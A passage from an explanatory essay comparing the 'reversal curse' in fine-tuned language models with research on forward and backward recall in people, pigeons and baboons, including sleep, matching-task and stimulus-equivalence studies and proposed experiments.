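Most of these experiments tested people within an hour. In *Sleep Enforces the Temporal Order in Memory* (2007), Drosopoulos, Windau and colleagues waited two nights before testing. They showed participants 32 triplets of unrelated words three times. The words in each triplet, A, B and C, appeared one after another in the same place on the screen. Thirteen participants slept that night and 13 stayed awake. Both groups slept the following night and took the test the next morning.

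For half of the tested triplets, the experimenters gave A and asked for B, then gave B and asked for C. For the other half, they started from C and worked backwards. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Group and direction | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Slept, forward | A → B: 58.7% | B → C: 59.6% |
| Slept, backward | C → B: 35.6% | B → A: 51.9% |
| Stayed awake, forward | A → B: 39.4% | B → C: 61.5% |
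| Stayed awake, backward | C → B: 37.5% | B → A: 46.2% |

Recall was better forwards than backwards overall, and sleep significantly affected only one of the four scores, the step from A to B. Drosopoulos and colleagues suggest that the sleeping brain strengthens the forward links by replaying new memories in their original order. In the group that stayed awake, the forward advantage was not statistically significant, and on the first question it was only 2 points.

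The experiment may exaggerate the asymmetry a little. On the first evening, the researchers tested participants on the other half of the triplets only in the forward direction, so the participants may have come to expect forward questions. But even the lowest backward score was 35.6%, two days after the participants had seen the words one at a time and in one order.

### Ruling out hidden backward practice

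People might be able to recall a pair backwards only because they have practiced in that direction without anyone noticing. Research on this question mostly uses matching tasks, which also work with animals. A participant sees a picture, called the sample, and chooses the picture that goes with it from two or more options. The pairings are arbitrary, so the participant learns them from feedback.

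The behavioural psychologist Murray Sidman used such tasks to study stimulus equivalence, the ability to treat different things as interchangeable. In 1982 Sidman and Tailby defined it by three abilities that a learner must show without training:

- **Reflexivity:** matching A to itself.
- **Symmetry:** matching B to A after learning to match A to B.
- **Transitivity:** matching A to C after learning to match A to B and B to C.

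Symmetry corresponds to the reversed questions put to language models, and transitivity to two-hop questions.

People usually pass the symmetry test, but Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 human studies and found flaws in nearly all of them. Most showed the sample and the options on the screen together, which might have trained people in both directions. Many also gave instructions hinting that the pairings worked both ways.

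Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task in which reversing a pairing leads to mistakes. It used pictures of hard-to-name objects and complex colour patterns. A participant might learn to choose pattern 5 when shown object 5, but object 8 when shown pattern 5. In a "conflict" trial, the participant sees pattern 5 and chooses between object 8, which is correct, and object 5. Someone who has learned the first pairing in both directions will be drawn to object 5. In a "no-conflict" trial, the wrong option has no such link to the item shown.

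In the first experiment, 20 people learned two sets of these one-way pairings over 480 trials. They were right on 71% of no-conflict trials and 54% of conflict trials. Another 20 learned one set of one-way pairings and one set of pairings that worked in both directions. They scored 92% on the two-way pairings, 81% on no-conflict trials and 55% on conflict trials. The first group's results show that people reverse pairings even when every pairing they learn is one-way.

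The second experiment tested another 20 people on one-way pairings but removed the sample one second before the options appeared. Accuracy was 75% on no-conflict trials and 58% on conflict trials, and 18 of the 20 did worse on the conflict trials, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing both pictures at once. The participants could still have mentally rehearsed the pairings backwards, but they had no reason to, because the feedback marked reversed answers as wrong.

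However, a matching task has the same weakness as a multiple-choice question for a language model. When object 5 is among the options, a person can recall in the trained direction that it goes with pattern 5. They can then choose object 5 because they see, or remember, that pattern 5 is the sample. The error shows that the person connects the two pictures, but not that pattern 5 alone would bring object 5 to mind. Word-pair experiments are better evidence of backward recall because the participant has to produce the missing word.

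### Symmetry in animals

Animals rarely pass even the matching test. Sidman and colleagues found no symmetry in monkeys or baboons in 1982, and pigeons failed an earlier version of Navarro and Wasserman's task that people passed. Of the 40 studies covered by Lionello-DeNolf's reviews of animal research, 16 found no evidence of symmetry and only seven found clear evidence, two in sea lions and five in pigeons, according to *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022).

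All seven successful studies gave the animals extra training. In most, the animals also learned to match each picture to itself. Urcuioli suggests this might help because a pigeon may treat a picture as one thing when it is the sample and as another when it is an option. A pigeon trained to choose B when shown A would then have learned nothing about B as a sample. Learning to match B to itself would connect B as a sample with B as an option.

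This closely resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse, and matching a picture to itself resembles Ma, Huang and colleagues' identity statements. Pigeons in one study succeeded without learning to match a picture to itself. They were taught instead to choose the picture that did not match the sample. Seeing each picture as both sample and choice may therefore matter more than matching it to itself. These parallels suggest experiments on models, but they don't show that pigeons and transformers fail for the same reason.

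Chartier and Fagot used a more sensitive test on 20 baboons and gave them no extra training. The baboons learned two pairings of shapes on a touch screen, which took an average of 64 blocks of 40 trials in the first round. They then had to learn pairings in the reverse direction, with the same partners in one condition and swapped partners in the other. Each baboon went through both conditions, with different shapes in each.

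The baboons took about a third fewer blocks than in the original training when the partners stayed the same and about three quarters more when the partners changed. If they had learned only the forward direction, the two conditions should have been equally hard. In the first block of reversed trials, they scored 54.1% with the same partners and 45.6% with changed partners, where chance is 50%. The gap was wider for the pairing each baboon had learned better, at 66% and 32.5%. On the first reversed trial of that pairing, before any feedback, 17 of the 20 baboons chose the original partner.

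The baboons' learning therefore carried over to the reverse direction, but much less than people's does. None reached the 80% target in the first block. Chartier and Fagot propose that people and baboons both store which items in a pair go together and which one comes first. The baboons may have trouble using what they know about which items go together when the order changes.

### Why the comparison with models is difficult

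Berglund and colleagues wrote that they knew of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one in their models. Research on word pairs supports this, since backward recall is usually equal to forward recall and is well above zero even when it is worse. However, most of the studies they cite on people are about repeating a whole list backwards, not recalling one item of a pair.

The conditions of learning also differ in several ways:

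| | People learning word pairs | Models fine-tuned on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner sees | Usually both words at once | Only earlier tokens when predicting each token |
| Practice | May rehearse in either order | Predict the text from left to right |
| Memory of learning | May recall studying the pair and reason from it | Have only their weights, unless the text is in the prompt |
| Exposure | One to five viewings in Kahana's experiment | 30 wordings per fact, repeated, in Berglund and colleagues' experiment |
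| Material | Usually familiar words | Invented names and descriptions |

Comparing people with models trained on only one order is unfair to the models, because people can rehearse a pair in both directions. Someone who repeats "casa, house, casa, house" practises both orders, even if the page showed only one. Kahana points out that Asch and Ebenholtz showed their pairs for long enough to allow this. Wollen, Fox and Lowry found a forward advantage when they showed one pair per second, which suggests that rehearsal matters. It would be fairer to compare people with models trained on both orders or with masked training, which can often answer in reverse.

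People can recall a pair backwards without having seen both words at once, though seeing them together makes rehearsal easier. Drosopoulos and colleagues' participants saw one word at a time and still recalled many pairs backwards. In models, too, the causal mask alone doesn't cause the failure on reversed questions.

People have another unfair advantage over language models because they can remember the learning episode. A person may remember seeing ABSENCE on the left of the screen and HOLLOW on the right, and can then recall either word from that memory. The closest equivalent for a language model is having the training document in its prompt, where reversal is easy. Waiting two days before the test doesn't remove this advantage, because people can remember such episodes for much longer.

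Models see each pair more times than people do, so the number of exposures can't explain why people do better. But people may see the pairs too few times to show an asymmetry that develops with long practice. In Waugh's experiment, 15 rounds of forward recall made people faster only in that direction. Most pair experiments also give people an advantage by using familiar words, which they don't have to learn.

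A direct comparison would give people and models the same facts under the same conditions. Researchers have begun to teach the same items to people and fine-tuned language models. In one such experiment, people learned from fewer examples and did better on new items that followed from what they had learned. Berglund and colleagues left the comparison with people to future work. A suitable experiment could show participants their sentences about invented people one word at a time, always with the name first, while a second task kept participants from rehearsing. Participants wouldn't expect a test, and some would take it weeks later, when they could no longer remember reading the sentences. If they could still name the person from the description, rehearsal and memory of reading the sentences would not explain the difference between people and models. If they could recall the description from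 the name but not the name from the description, people would share much more of the asymmetry than the word-pair experiments suggest.

### What human memory can reveal about the cause

The human evidence rules out one general explanation of the reversal curse, that any learner who meets a fact in only one order must store it in only one direction. It also shows that a learner can answer in both directions without a single symmetric link. In the effects of practice on related pairs and on response times, recalling B from A helped people with that direction but not with the other. This resembles what we would expect if training strengthened only the predictions it requires.

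But this resemblance doesn't identify the cause in models. Nobody knows what people's brains predict while they read a pair, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a training objective from those of rehearsal or memory for the episode. Kahana also shows that a single link between two items can produce the same recall scores as two links, one for each direction, and that a symmetric link can produce unequal forward and backward scores. Similar behaviour in people and transformers is therefore weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Experiments that change a model's training, such as never hiding the first item, give far more direct evidence of the cause.

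Kahana's test may be easier to interpret in models than in people. Aenugu and Huber objected to the human results because a first test can affect the second. This can't happen in a model whose weights stay the same when it answers a question. Researchers could ask for each fact twice in the same direction, with different wording, and once in reverse, then compare the two values of Q. The test needs a model that answers a fair number of reversed questions correctly, such as LLaDA or a model fine-tuned with masked copies. A model with ordinary fine-tuning would give too few correct answers to compare.
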